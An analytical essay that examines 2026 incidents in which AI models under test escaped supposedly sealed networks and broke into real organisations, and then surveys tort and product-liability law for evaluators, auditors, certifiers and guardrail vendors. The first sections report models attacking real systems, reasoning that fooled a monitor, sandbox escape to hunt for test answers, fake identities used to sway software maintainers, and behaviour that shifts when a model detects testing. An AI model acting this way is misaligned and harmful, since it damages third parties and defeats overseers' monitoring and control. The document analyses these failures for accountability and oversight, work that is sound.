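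Irregular's explanation for the failed log review is partly reasonable. The logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, and Irregular says that breaches occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, so software that looks for attacks would produce almost nothing but false alarms. But a reviewer could have looked for connections to outside addresses instead. A network that is supposed to be sealed should have none, so even one is worth investigating. This check is much harder in tests that allow some internet access, which is another reason to establish what the companies had agreed.

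Anthropic also had a gap in monitoring, because it generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts after the tests had run. In August it admitted that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and that its security work had missed outside tests most of all.

More monitoring might not have been enough. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors, itself an AI model, on the transcripts from the breaches. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about 50%.

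The September assessment described a way for the model to stop, a control that neither company had mentioned before. The early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task. The command failed because Anthropic's test software was misconfigured, and the model tried to give up seven more times. The research model lost its target when the test environment shut the machine down after 24 hours, and then searched for it. Anthropic later reran that episode with a command for ending an impossible task, and the model always gave up within four turns. A working stop command might have prevented both breaches, even with the network open.

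Anthropic has since asked everyone who tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Testers should seal the network by default and check that it is sealed before every evaluation, confirm that the task is solvable, state what is off limits, and use a monitor that stops any run that breaks the rules. Most of this work falls to the tester, but if something goes wrong again, it will be easier to tell who had agreed to check what.

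### One issue or several?

Irregular says that all the breaches its customers disclosed were "the same underlying issue", which it traces to a single test scenario. The claim of a common cause is defensible, since every breach needed an internet connection that should not have been there. But a single scenario doesn't fit Anthropic's account, in which each of the July incidents involved a different fictional scenario and the January breach involved another test. Also, one test machine was directly online, while in two other tests the model could get online through other machines in the environment, so fixing one kind of connection would not necessarily have fixed the other.

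If one fault affected four customers over several months, only Irregular was in a position to see the pattern, because each developer could see only its own tests. In that respect, a single issue is worse for Irregular than several separate ones.

*This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reported that critics were calling Irregular's report "marketing spin". The criticism has some merit, because Irregular gives the rate of breaches but not the number of tests, how many organisations the models broke into, or when. Irregular also says that it waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", although Google had not yet confirmed its breaches. Irregular may owe its customers confidentiality, which would limit what it could publish, but a reader can't reconstruct the failure from its report alone.

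Experts also disagreed about how basic the failure was. In Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy said keeping models offline during tests was a matter of "basic control measures". Matt Fredrikson, who runs the testing firm Gray Swan, thought the industry probably needed new best practices. Mittelsteadt seems closer to right about the Irregular breaches, because ordinary isolation would have prevented them. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according to Semafor's source.

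Anthropic was more generous than Irregular's critics. It wrote that it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", in keeping with a culture of blameless postmortems. In these, an engineering team looks for the causes of a failure without accusing anyone, so that people will speak freely. This is a sensible way to make repairs, but it doesn't help much with deciding who should pay. The phrase "as if" is not an admission, and Anthropic was talking about fixes, not compensation.

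### What changed in September

In July Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) On this view, Claude attacked real systems because it believed the prompt's description of its surroundings. In September Anthropic withdrew much of this diagnosis. It now also blames biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence against doing what it wants, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to finish a task. It conceded that in July it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs.

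Much of the new evidence concerns Mythos 5. Anthropic showed each piece of output from the run, on its own, to separate copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the output to be from real systems. During the run, the model clearly identified evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its attack, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that possibility in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%, but still went ahead in roughly 45% of reruns, as often as before. It reliably abandoned its original plan only when a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of reruns.

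In July, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism. But in reruns from the same point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might have stopped later in some reruns, but its good behaviour in the original run may well have been luck.

Opus 4.7 had a different problem. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it had permission to attack. A notice on the target system forbidding access cut how often it interacted with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero. These results make the prompt, which was Anthropic's, look more important.

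Anthropic also disclosed a training decision that did not involve Irregular. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible and one without. It released the version without them because employees found it more usable and safety tests showed only a small difference between the two. Anthropic now thinks leaving the exercises out was a mistake.

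These findings shift some of the blame to Anthropic, but they don't excuse Irregular. The breaches needed both an open network and a model willing to attack what it found there, and Anthropic still believes that isolation would have prevented them. Developers pay for these tests because they don't yet know how a new model will behave, and isolation is meant to contain risks that include a badly behaved model. Irregular therefore can't put much of the blame on the model, though Anthropic should have told Irregular about any faults it knew of. Anthropic had described milder forms of both faults in earlier public documents, but it is unknown whether it discussed them with Irregular.

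The other companies have not followed Anthropic. Irregular does not believe the website breach shows anything notable about any particular model. That view favours its customers, but it leaves Irregular's own environment as the main cause. Google does not consider Gemini's behaviour misaligned, and says the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. That may be correct, but Google has not published an analysis like Anthropic's that would let outsiders check.

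An independent review may help. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate all four of Anthropic's incidents, with wide access to transcripts and permission for employees to share confidential information. The initial term was eight weeks, but METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that METR's access to Anthropic was expanding.

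Readers of the eventual report should check the terms METR worked under. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose that Anthropic had the right to veto publication and redact any part of a separate METR review that month, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers expect different terms in future.

### Two cases with different causes

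The escape from OpenAI's own test environment is easier to attribute because no outside tester was involved. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes an environment with no route to the internet except an internal service that fetched software. The models exploited a previously unknown flaw in that service, got online and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, and disclosed it on 16 July, five days before OpenAI said its models were responsible.

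OpenAI controlled the network, the monitoring and the models, so it can't blame a vendor's misconfiguration. But it had tried to seal the network, and its models got out through a flaw nobody knew about. This is arguably less careless than leaving a connection open, but more worrying as evidence of what the models can do. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the models coordinated on an unauthorised message board. The investigators needed AI's help and used an estimated $400,000 of OpenAI's own credits. They warned that this could weaken the investigation, according to Perrigo (2026), in *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*.

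The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave models internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. The prompt listed the networks the models were allowed to attack and some systems that were off limits, but did not specify what they were allowed to do on the open internet. The institute identified 19 unsanctioned events in tests that began on 25 July. OpenAI's model caused two, and Anthropic's models caused the rest. In the most serious event, Mythos 5 invented identities and tried to influence the maintainers of real software. Robinson reports that the attempt failed and that the institute found no resulting harm.

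Here the network worked as intended, but the institute had chosen to allow access without clear rules on what the models could use it for. Its monitoring did detect unusual data transfers on 28 July, and staff contained the activity within about an hour, whereas the breaches at Irregular went unnoticed for months.

It is less clear how far the models have improved since. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about why newer models behaved better. Their training may have improved, or they may have recognised that they were being tested.

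### Who had to report under US law?

Probably none of the companies had to report the Irregular breaches under the main state laws on frontier AI. California, New York and Illinois require developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents", which all three states define identically. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) applies the definition to the Hugging Face breach. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

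The remaining category covers a model that uses deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena conclude that the Hugging Face breach arguably doesn't qualify, mainly because the link to catastrophe is weak.

KQED says California's law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. The wording that Arnold and Llerena quote is narrower. It excludes tests designed to elicit the deception, but OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking ability.

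The breaches at Irregular fit the definition less well than the Hugging Face case. None of the companies has reported an injury, the models used connections that were already open, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide what they had done. Google was therefore probably right that these laws did not require it to disclose anything. Even if they had applied, California's law requires only a report to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, not a public announcement. The laws also place the duty on developers, so Irregular had none, even though it knew about all four customers' cases.

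State data-breach laws put the duty to tell users mainly on the organisation whose data was taken. An organisation can't do that if it doesn't know about the breach, and those that Anthropic contacted in July hadn't known. Once they knew, their duty would depend on where the users lived and what the model had taken. Many of these laws cover only certain kinds of personal data, which might not include a list of email addresses.

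In practice, disclosure was mostly voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed their breaches about a week after learning of them, and Google took about seven weeks. Irregular, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic did not answer Martin's questions about possible legal action by the breached organisations or contact from law enforcement.

### The records an investigator needs

Arnold and Llerena note that where the state laws do apply, a report needs little more than the date and a brief summary. That would not be enough to work out who held each control at Irregular. An investigator would want at least the following:

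| Record | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|
| Contract and written test specification | Whether Irregular had promised a sealed network, and who had agreed to check it |
| Network settings, with dated changes | When the connection opened, and whether someone opened it on purpose |
| Checks made before each run | Whether anyone tested the isolation or searched for the fictional name |
| Every version of the prompt, with its author | Who told the models that they were offline, and what was off limits |
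| Complete transcripts and network logs | What the models did and which systems they contacted |
| Monitoring alerts and decisions about them | Whether the monitor missed the breach or someone dismissed the alert |
| Messages between the companies | Who knew about the breach, and when |
| The breached organisation's server logs | What the models read, copied, changed or deleted |

An investigator needs to check the transcripts against the network and server logs, because a transcript includes the model's own explanation of events, which was misleading in Mythos 5's case. The investigator also needs the exact version of the model. Anthropic revised its diagnosis partly by rerunning the models from different points in the transcripts, which it couldn't have done if it had deleted the models. An outside investigator would need either the same access or someone trustworthy to run the experiments.

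Companies may lose some of these records before anyone asks for them. In US federal courts, a company that reasonably expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. If it doesn't, and the records can't be replaced, the court can order measures to remedy the harm to the other side. Robinson points out that the most serious sanctions require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of the evidence. An organisation that doesn't know it was breached has no reason to save anything. Anthropic found the January breach in August, so if the breached organisation kept server logs for only six months, the relevant ones were probably gone by the time anyone told it to look.

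## Suing a vendor, auditor or certifier without a contract

The organisations that AI models broke into during Irregular's tests had no contract with Irregular or with the AI companies. A bank's customers have no contract with the bank's guardrail vendor either. People in this position have to sue in tort. A liability cap in the vendor's contract with its customer usually doesn't bind them, but they have to prove more than that customer would.

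A negligence claimant has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, that it was less careful than a reasonable firm would have been, that this caused the loss, and that the law compensates that kind of loss. A firm that relied on a report and lost money often fails to establish a duty, because courts are reluctant to let strangers sue over careless statements. Someone injured because a safety check failed is more likely to establish a duty, but may struggle to prove carelessness and causation.

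### Firms that relied on a report

In 1924 the New York accountants Touche, Niven & Co. audited a rubber importer, Fred Stern, and gave it 32 certified copies of a balance sheet that showed a net worth of about $1.07 million, but Stern was insolvent. An employee had written $706,843 of invented sales into the ledger. The auditors never checked the entry, and the 17 invoices behind it had no shipping or order numbers. A lender called Ultramares, which had insisted on seeing a certified balance sheet, lent Stern money and lost it. A jury awarded Ultramares $187,576 from the auditors.

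New York's highest court overturned the award. In *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, Cardozo (1931) agreed that a jury could find the audit careless, but held that the auditors did not owe Ultramares a duty of care. He reasoned that otherwise one mistake could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". He contrasted the auditors with public weighers who had certified the weight of some beans and given the buyer a copy. The weighers owed the buyer a duty because the purpose of the weighing was to inform the buyer, whereas Stern could show its balance sheet to anyone.

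This rule does not protect auditors who lie. Cardozo counted pretending to know something as fraud, and lenders who relied on the certificate could sue for it. The court therefore ordered a new trial on the fraud claim. A company that can prove an evaluator never ran the tests in its report has a much better claim than one that can only prove the evaluator ran them badly.

Most American states now follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of American law. Under it, a business that carelessly supplies false information is liable to the people it means to guide, or to a limited group that it knows its client means to guide. Those people must have justifiably relied on the information in the kind of transaction it was meant to influence. The business doesn't need to know their names, but it isn't liable to everyone who might foreseeably read the information.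 New York is stricter and, in claims against accountants, also requires some conduct that links the accountant to the claimant.

In the 1980s a few courts went further and protected every foreseeable reader, but most others have refused to. California's Supreme Court chose the section 552 rule in *J. F. Shea Co., Inc. v. Arthur Young & Company* (1992), usually called *Bily v. Arthur Young*. It reasoned that an auditor's liability could be far out of proportion to its fault, and that sophisticated investors can investigate for themselves or protect themselves by contract. A Massachusetts court also reasoned, in a ruling included in the Berkman Klein Center's course reading *Economic Harm*, that the client supplies the information and controls who sees the report. Investors who sued over credit ratings met similar objections.

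English law reached much the same position. In *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked a client's bank whether the client was creditworthy. The bank replied favourably but "without responsibility", the client failed, and the agency lost £17,000. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that someone who takes responsibility for a statement can owe a duty to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost the case because the bank had disclaimed responsibility.

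*Caparo v. Dickman* (1990) limited this duty. Caparo took over a company after reading its audited accounts, which allegedly showed a profit of £1.3 million when there had been a loss of more than £400,000. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty as an investor, because the audit was meant to help shareholders supervise the management, not decide whether to buy shares. A duty requires that the harm was foreseeable, that the relationship was close enough, and that imposing the duty is fair, just and reasonable. For a report, this normally means the author must have known it would reach the claimant, or a group including the claimant, for a particular kind of transaction.

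### Merrick Bank v. Savvis

Merrick Bank handled card payments for about 125,000 merchants. In early 2004 it wanted CardSystems to process payments, but only once CardSystems had Visa's security certification, the forerunner of PCI DSS. Merrick had good reason to insist, because the card networks could make it pay for losses that its processor caused. CardSystems hired Savvis to assess its security. In June 2004 Savvis recommended that Visa recognise CardSystems as fully compliant, and Merrick let CardSystems start work.

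In May 2005 CardSystems told Merrick that hackers had broken in. The hackers had been copying card data for months and may have taken the details of 40 million cards. Investigators found that CardSystems had stored unencrypted card data for more than five years, including when Savvis assessed the company. Merrick sued Savvis in 2008 for negligence and negligent misrepresentation. Merrick claimed $16 million in fraud losses, legal fees and penalties, according to Hunton's *Liability for Data Security Auditors*.

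Savvis asked the court to end the case without a trial, and it had a good precedent. The same court had already dismissed a claim against Savvis by Cumis, which insured credit unions that issued cards. The court held that Savvis had told the credit unions nothing that set them apart from everyone else in the card networks. Savvis argued that Merrick was likewise one of many banks that might have done business with CardSystems.

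Jorgenson (2010) let Merrick's claim go ahead in *Merrick Bank Corporation v. Savvis, Inc. et al*. Merrick said it was one of only seven banks that had sought to use CardSystems, and that it had made certification a condition. The judge held that Merrick had adequately alleged that it belonged to a limited group whose decisions Savvis meant to influence. Savvis pointed out that every page of its report bore the words "Not for redistribution", but the judge thought evidence of normal industry practice might weaken that argument.

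Merrick also nearly lost over the deadline for suing. Arizona, where the breach happened, allows two years for such claims, but the judge applied Utah's longer limit because Merrick suffered its financial loss there.

At this stage, the judge had to assume that Merrick's allegations were true. There seems to be no later published ruling on whether Savvis was careless. The case therefore helps a relying bank establish a duty, but it doesn't show how hard the rest of the claim would be.

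A card issuer may also do better than Cumis did if it sues the breached company itself. IAPP's *Court reverses Heartland negligence claim ruling, case proceeds* describes how the Fifth Circuit revived card-issuing banks' negligence claim against Heartland after a trial court had dismissed it under New Jersey's economic loss rule.

### Relying on a published AI evaluation

Suppose an AI company pays an evaluator to test a model and publishes the report, which finds that the model rarely helps with fraud. A bank reads it, builds its assistant on the model and loses €4 million to fraudsters. The bank would probably lose a claim against the evaluator under American or English law, because it is one of thousands of companies that might have read the report, and the evaluator wrote it to help the AI company decide whether to release the model.

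The bank's chances would be much better if the AI company had told the evaluator that seven banks were waiting for the result and would use the model only if it passed. The bank can also try to establish that kind of relationship itself by writing to the evaluator before deploying the model, describing its plans and asking for a "reliance letter", in which the evaluator accepts that the bank may rely on the report. Accountants and surveyors sometimes provide these. An evaluator may well refuse, charge a fee or insist on a liability cap, but if it refuses, the bank at least has a reason not to rely too heavily on the report.

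Even if the evaluator owed the bank a duty of care, the bank must identify a false statement in the evaluator's report. The statement "The model refused 97% of our fraud prompts" can be true even if the model does badly on the bank's own traffic. If the report warns that results may not carry over to other uses, the bank will struggle to show that it was justified in relying on the report. English courts also ask whether the loss is the kind the advice was meant to guard against, so an evaluator that tested only the model's hacking skills would probably not be liable for fraud losses.

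### People hurt when a safety check fails

Section 324A of the Restatement applies to a firm that provides a service to one party and should recognise that the service is necessary to protect someone else or their property. A firm that performs such a service carelessly is liable for the resulting physical harm if its carelessness increased the risk, if it had taken over a duty that its customer owed to the injured person, or if someone relied on it to do the job properly.

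English courts have reached opposite results in two similar cases. In *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock Marine* (1995), a ship with a cracked hull stopped off Puerto Rico. A surveyor from a classification society, which inspects ships and certifies that they meet its standards, first recommended permanent repairs but then let the ship continue with temporary ones. The ship sank about a week later with cargo worth some $6 million. The House of Lords held that the society owed the cargo owners no duty of care, even though they had lost physical property. International rules already divided the risk between shipowners and cargo owners, who both insured against it, and the Lords did not want to upset that arrangement. They also took into account that the society was a non-profit body working for safety at sea.

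In *Perrett v. Collins* (1998), an inspector certified that a home-built light aircraft was fit to fly, although its propeller allegedly did not match its gearbox. The aircraft crashed on a test flight and injured a passenger. The Court of Appeal held that the inspector and his association owed the passenger a duty of care. A passenger could not examine the gearbox or negotiate with the inspector, and the aircraft could not lawfully fly without approval.

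Suppose a clinic's chat assistant answers questions about medicines, and a vendor runs a guardrail meant to block dangerous advice about doses. The vendor releases an untested update, the guardrail stops recognising doses, and a patient ends up in hospital. The patient looks more like the passenger in *Perrett* than the cargo owners in *Marc Rich*.

Under section 324A, the vendor could argue that it did not increase the risk, because the patient was no worse off than without a guardrail. The patient's best reply would be that the clinic relied on the guardrail, for instance by no longer asking a nurse to check the assistant's answers. The claim would be weaker if the vendor sold a general filter and didn't know that clinics used it. The patient must also show that the vendor was careless. A guardrail that misses 5% of harmful messages after competent testing may be as good as anyone could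 reasonably make it, but releasing an update without any testing is hard to defend.

A bank customer who loses money after a missed detection can't use section 324A, because it covers only physical harm. The customer would normally do better to sue the bank.

### The PIP breast implants

The largest test of a certifier's liability concerns Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French company that secretly filled breast implants with cheap, unapproved silicone gel. Its notified body, the German company TÜV Rheinland, approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of the implants in 2004. TÜV carried out 13 inspections by January 2010 without finding a breach of the rules, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. French inspectors discovered the fraud in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation within weeks. It had sold nearly a million defective implants,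 affecting an estimated 400,000 women.

A German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt, sued TÜV, a notified body, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what notified bodies had to do. The EU court ruled in 2017 that they had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records. But if there were signs that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to meet their obligations. *Dispositif médical non conforme* (Wery, 2017) stresses that the manufacturer remains primarily responsible, although liability can extend to the notified body. National law determines when patients can claim compensation.

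The German court then rejected Schmitt's claim because she had not shown that TÜV had any such warning. In another case in 2020, it accepted that German law could in principle make a notified body liable to patients.

French courts disagreed about whether TÜV was liable. A commercial court in Toulon held TÜV and its French sister company liable in 2013, an appeal court overturned that judgment, and France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, restored the claim in 2018 (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021). In January 2021 the appeal court in Versailles rejected claims by more than 200 women living in Sweden.

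A month later the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence, which had cleared TÜV in 2015, found it liable. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) records that the court admitted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 who had not proved that they had the certified model. The Paris court held TÜV liable that May, but only from September 2006. TÜV's lawyer argued that this contradicted both the EU ruling and the Versailles decision, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP*.

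In *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), the Cour de cassation settled that TÜV was at fault. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year. The purchase records showed this plainly, and TÜV's auditors admitted checking the purchasing department. The court held that the mismatch was an obvious warning sign that justified an unannounced visit. It also upheld the liability of TÜV's French sister company, which had worked on the audits as a subcontractor.

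The court did not settle how much TÜV owed. The Aix judges had made TÜV pay for implants from April 2001 onward, although PIP switched gels in late 2002 and TÜV's auditors should have noticed in November 2004. The Cour de cassation found this contradictory and sent the question to the appeal court in Lyon. It also overturned the Versailles decision and the Paris court's 2006 starting date, and sent those cases to Lyon. Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, cite two further Cour de cassation rulings from 2024 on the certifier's liability for failing to make unannounced inspections or follow up on warning signs.

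French law made these claims easier. Under article 1240 of the Civil Code, a person whose fault harms someone else must compensate them, with no separate duty-of-care test like the one in *Ultramares* or *Caparo*. The French courts therefore argued about what TÜV should have noticed, not whether it owed the women a duty of care.

### The companies breached in 2026

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, may not help the companies that AI models broke into during the 2026 tests. It lets victims sue for damage or loss, and a person who did what the models did would very likely have broken it. But it requires intentional or knowing conduct, and neither Irregular nor the AI companies seem to have intended to enter a stranger's computer.

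In *AI Gone Rogue*, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) think recklessness might be enough. They point to a clause that covers anyone who "intentionally accesses a protected computer without authorization" and recklessly causes damage. They argue that a company is reckless if it switches off a powerful model's safeguards, tells it to hack and leaves it connected to outside networks.

The weakness of this argument is that the clause requires intentional access, even though recklessness is enough for the damage. Cohen and colleagues cite a 1991 decision that upheld the conviction of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread further than he expected, and a case in which Porsche sent a software update that allegedly damaged a customer's car. But Morris meant to release his program into other people's computers and Porsche meant to update the car, whereas Anthropic believed its models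 were attacking fictional companies on a sealed network. The CFAA also rules out civil claims for negligent design or manufacture of software.

According to Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026), criminal intent is hardest to prove when an agent does something its operator could not reasonably have anticipated. A court can treat someone who deliberately avoids learning the truth as knowing it. The same argument could apply to a company that ignores earlier warnings, so a tester with another open network would find it harder to claim surprise after the disclosures of July 2026.

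The advisory also discusses *Amazon v. Perplexity*, in which a judge thought Amazon would probably succeed on some of its claims over an AI shopping agent. Perplexity kept sending its agent into customers' accounts after Amazon had told it to stop, so the access was clearly deliberate. The ruling is on hold during an appeal.

Negligence is more plausible because it doesn't require intent. Courts sometimes judge carelessness by comparing the cost of a precaution with the expected harm it would prevent, a test called the Learned Hand formula. Suppose that checking the network before each test costs $20,000 a year and reduces the yearly chance of a $1 million breach from 5% to 1%. The check prevents $40,000 of expected harm a year, so under this test it is careless to skip it. The breached companies can also point to the connections to outside addresses, which nobody noticed for months, as a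 warning sign like PIP's missing gel orders.

A breached company that is unsure whom to sue can sue both Irregular and the AI company and leave them to argue over who controlled what. In California, the AI company can't escape liability just by saying its model acted autonomously, because a recent state law largely rules out that defence.

The kind of loss is the harder problem, because many courts would call it pure economic loss if a model copied some data and the company paid for an investigation and new passwords. A deleted account is closer to property damage, but courts disagree about whether data counts as property. The companies could argue that they are a small, identifiable group, not the indeterminate class that worried Cardozo. They could also distinguish *Marc Rich*, because they had never agreed with anyone how to share the risk of an AI test.

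The defendants will probably try to reduce any award by blaming the breached companies' own security. Lowenstein Sandler, a US law firm, lists weak passwords and credentials left on an exposed page among the ways Anthropic's models got in. Poor security is a fair reason to reduce damages but not to deny them. The firm also points out that the party that caused the harm may hold the main record of it, so the claimants would need a court to order disclosure.

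### Would a working tool have prevented the harm?

The breached companies should find causation fairly easy to prove, because Anthropic believes a sealed network would have prevented the breaches. The PIP claimants also had strong evidence of causation. PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming, so the French courts concluded that an unannounced visit would have exposed it. A phone call to the supplier of the approved gel would also have exposed it.

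Causation is harder to prove when a guardrail misses a harmful message. Suppose a competently built guardrail would miss 50 of every 1,000 harmful messages, but a vendor's carelessly built one missed 80. If the better guardrail would have caught everything the vendor's caught, it would have prevented only 30 of the 80 misses. A claimant harmed by one of the 80 therefore has a 37.5% chance of having been harmed by the vendor's carelessness, and courts normally require more than 50%.

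If a competent tool has a miss rate of *m* and the actual tool has a miss rate of *a*, the competent tool would have avoided a share 1 − *m*/*a* of the actual tool's misses. That share exceeds half only if the actual miss rate is more than double the competent one.

| Actual misses per 1,000 | Misses a competent tool would have prevented | Chance that carelessness caused a given miss |
|---|---|---|
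| 60 | 10 | 17% |
| 80 | 30 | 37.5% |
| 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 150 | 100 | 67% |
| 400 | 350 | 87.5% |

If claimants had only these statistics, the results would be rather arbitrary. If the guardrail missed 80 cases, all 80 victims would lose, although carelessness harmed 30 of them. If it missed 150, all 150 victims could win, including the 50 who would have been harmed even with a competent guardrail.

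An expert can sometimes run the harmful message through the version the vendor used before the faulty update. If the old version blocks it, the claimant no longer needs to argue from averages. The test works only if someone has kept the exact message, the settings and the old version, so a claimant's lawyer should ask the vendor to preserve them straight away.

The claimant also has to show that catching the message would have prevented the harm. A fraudster whose message is blocked may reword it and try again. A monitor's alert helps only if someone reads it and acts on it. If a working monitor would have raised an alert 95% of the time, but the bank's staff would have acted in time on only half of its alerts, the chance of preventing the harm is 47.5%, which is under half, so the claim fails. For some financial losses that depend on what a third party would have done, English courts can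 instead award a share of the loss in proportion to the lost chance.

### Should more people be able to sue?

The main argument against wider duties is still Cardozo's. An evaluator that charges a fixed fee for a test could face claims from every company that uses the model. It would probably respond by raising its prices, filling its reports with disclaimers or refusing to publish them. That would be a loss, because public evaluations are often the only information about a model that doesn't come from its developer. Businesses can also protect themselves by asking for their own tests or buying insurance.

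Wider duties can also shift liability to whoever still has money. TÜV's lawyer said the company was a scapegoat, sued because it was solvent, according to Euronews (2021). This is partly true, since PIP was bankrupt and its founder died in 2019. But TÜV was paid to check PIP, and the French courts blamed it for missing a warning in records its auditors had inspected, not for failing to prevent every fraud.

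Cardozo's concern is also weaker when people are physically hurt, because liability can't exceed the harm to those who were injured. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that in February 2023 the Aix court awarded 13 victims an average of €16,555 each. If all 13,456 women whose claims that court had admitted received the same, TÜV would owe about €223 million, a large but not indeterminate sum. The women could not have negotiated with TÜV or arranged their own inspection of PIP's factory. Without a claim against the certifier, many might have got nothing. In 2021 their lawyer told DW, the German broadcaster, that he knew of no compensation wins in other countries.

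Some proposals would make breach easier to prove instead of extending the duty. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, Htin suggests that courts should presume an AI developer negligent after an unexplainable harm unless the developer can show that it followed a recognised standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001. This would help claimants who can't inspect the software. Applied to oversight vendors, though, it could protect firms whose products work badly, because a vendor could follow ISO/IEC 42001 carefully and still sell a guardrail that misses half of all harmful messages.

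A narrower rule would impose a duty on any checker who knows that someone else needs its approval before going ahead. It would cover Savvis, the aircraft inspector and TÜV, and an evaluator whose approval a known group of banks was waiting for. It would not cover an evaluator that publishes its findings for anyone to read. But most guardrails and monitors don't approve anything in advance, so the clinic's patient would still need a rule like section 324A, and the bank's customer would still have no good claim against the vendor.

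## Treating faulty oversight software as a defective product

In the EU, the clinic's patient will soon have an easier claim. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers strictly liable for certain harm from defective products and counts software as a product. The patient will have to prove a defect, a loss that the Directive covers, and a causal link between the two, but not that the vendor owed them a duty of care or was careless.

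The new rules apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. The first published text said "after 9 December", while the old law covered products marketed before that date, so neither covered products marketed on the day itself. A correction has since fixed this, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

Older tools stay under the 1985 directive, which left it unclear whether software was a product. But a substantially modified product counts as a new one, even if the modification is a software update. If a vendor replaces the model inside a 2025 guardrail, and this increases the risk in a way the original risk assessment didn't foresee, the guardrail probably comes under the new rules from that day.

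### Is the tool a product, and who made it?

Software is a product whether the customer installs it or rents it over the internet, so a guardrail or monitor qualifies. It is usually also a component, meaning an item integrated into or connected to another product, in this case the chat assistant.

Components include "related services", which are digital services that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The recitals give the example of live traffic data for a navigation system. A constantly updated feed of known attacks looks similar when a guardrail needs it to recognise those attacks. The Directive does not cover ordinary services, such as staff reading a monitor's alerts.

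Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. The volunteers behind a free guardrail library are therefore not liable, but a company that builds the library into a product it markets is liable for the library's defects.

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or markets it under their own name. The clinic that offers an assistant under its own name is therefore the assistant's manufacturer, even if it bought every part and charges patients nothing. The guardrail's vendor is liable as a component maker if the clinic agreed to have the guardrail integrated and a defect in it made the assistant defective. If the vendor is outside the EU, the patient can also sue any importer or authorised representative it has.

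### What makes a guardrail defective?

A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that the law requires or that a person is entitled to expect. Courts look at what the public at large may expect, not what the particular claimant expected. They consider the product's design and presentation, its foreseeable use and misuse, and how it works with other products. Under Article 7, if a product's "very purpose is to prevent damage", they must also take into account any failure to fulfil that purpose. The recitals give smoke alarms as an example, and the factor fits oversight tools well too.

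A missed detection is not automatically a defect, because the court weighs the failure along with other circumstances. A vendor can argue that nobody is entitled to expect a perfect text classifier, and that missing 50 harmful messages in 1,000 is as good as such tools get. The patient can reply that nobody would accept a smoke alarm that missed one fire in twenty. The vendor probably has the better argument if its miss rate is close to the best available. However, the vendor can't rely on having published that rate, because a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

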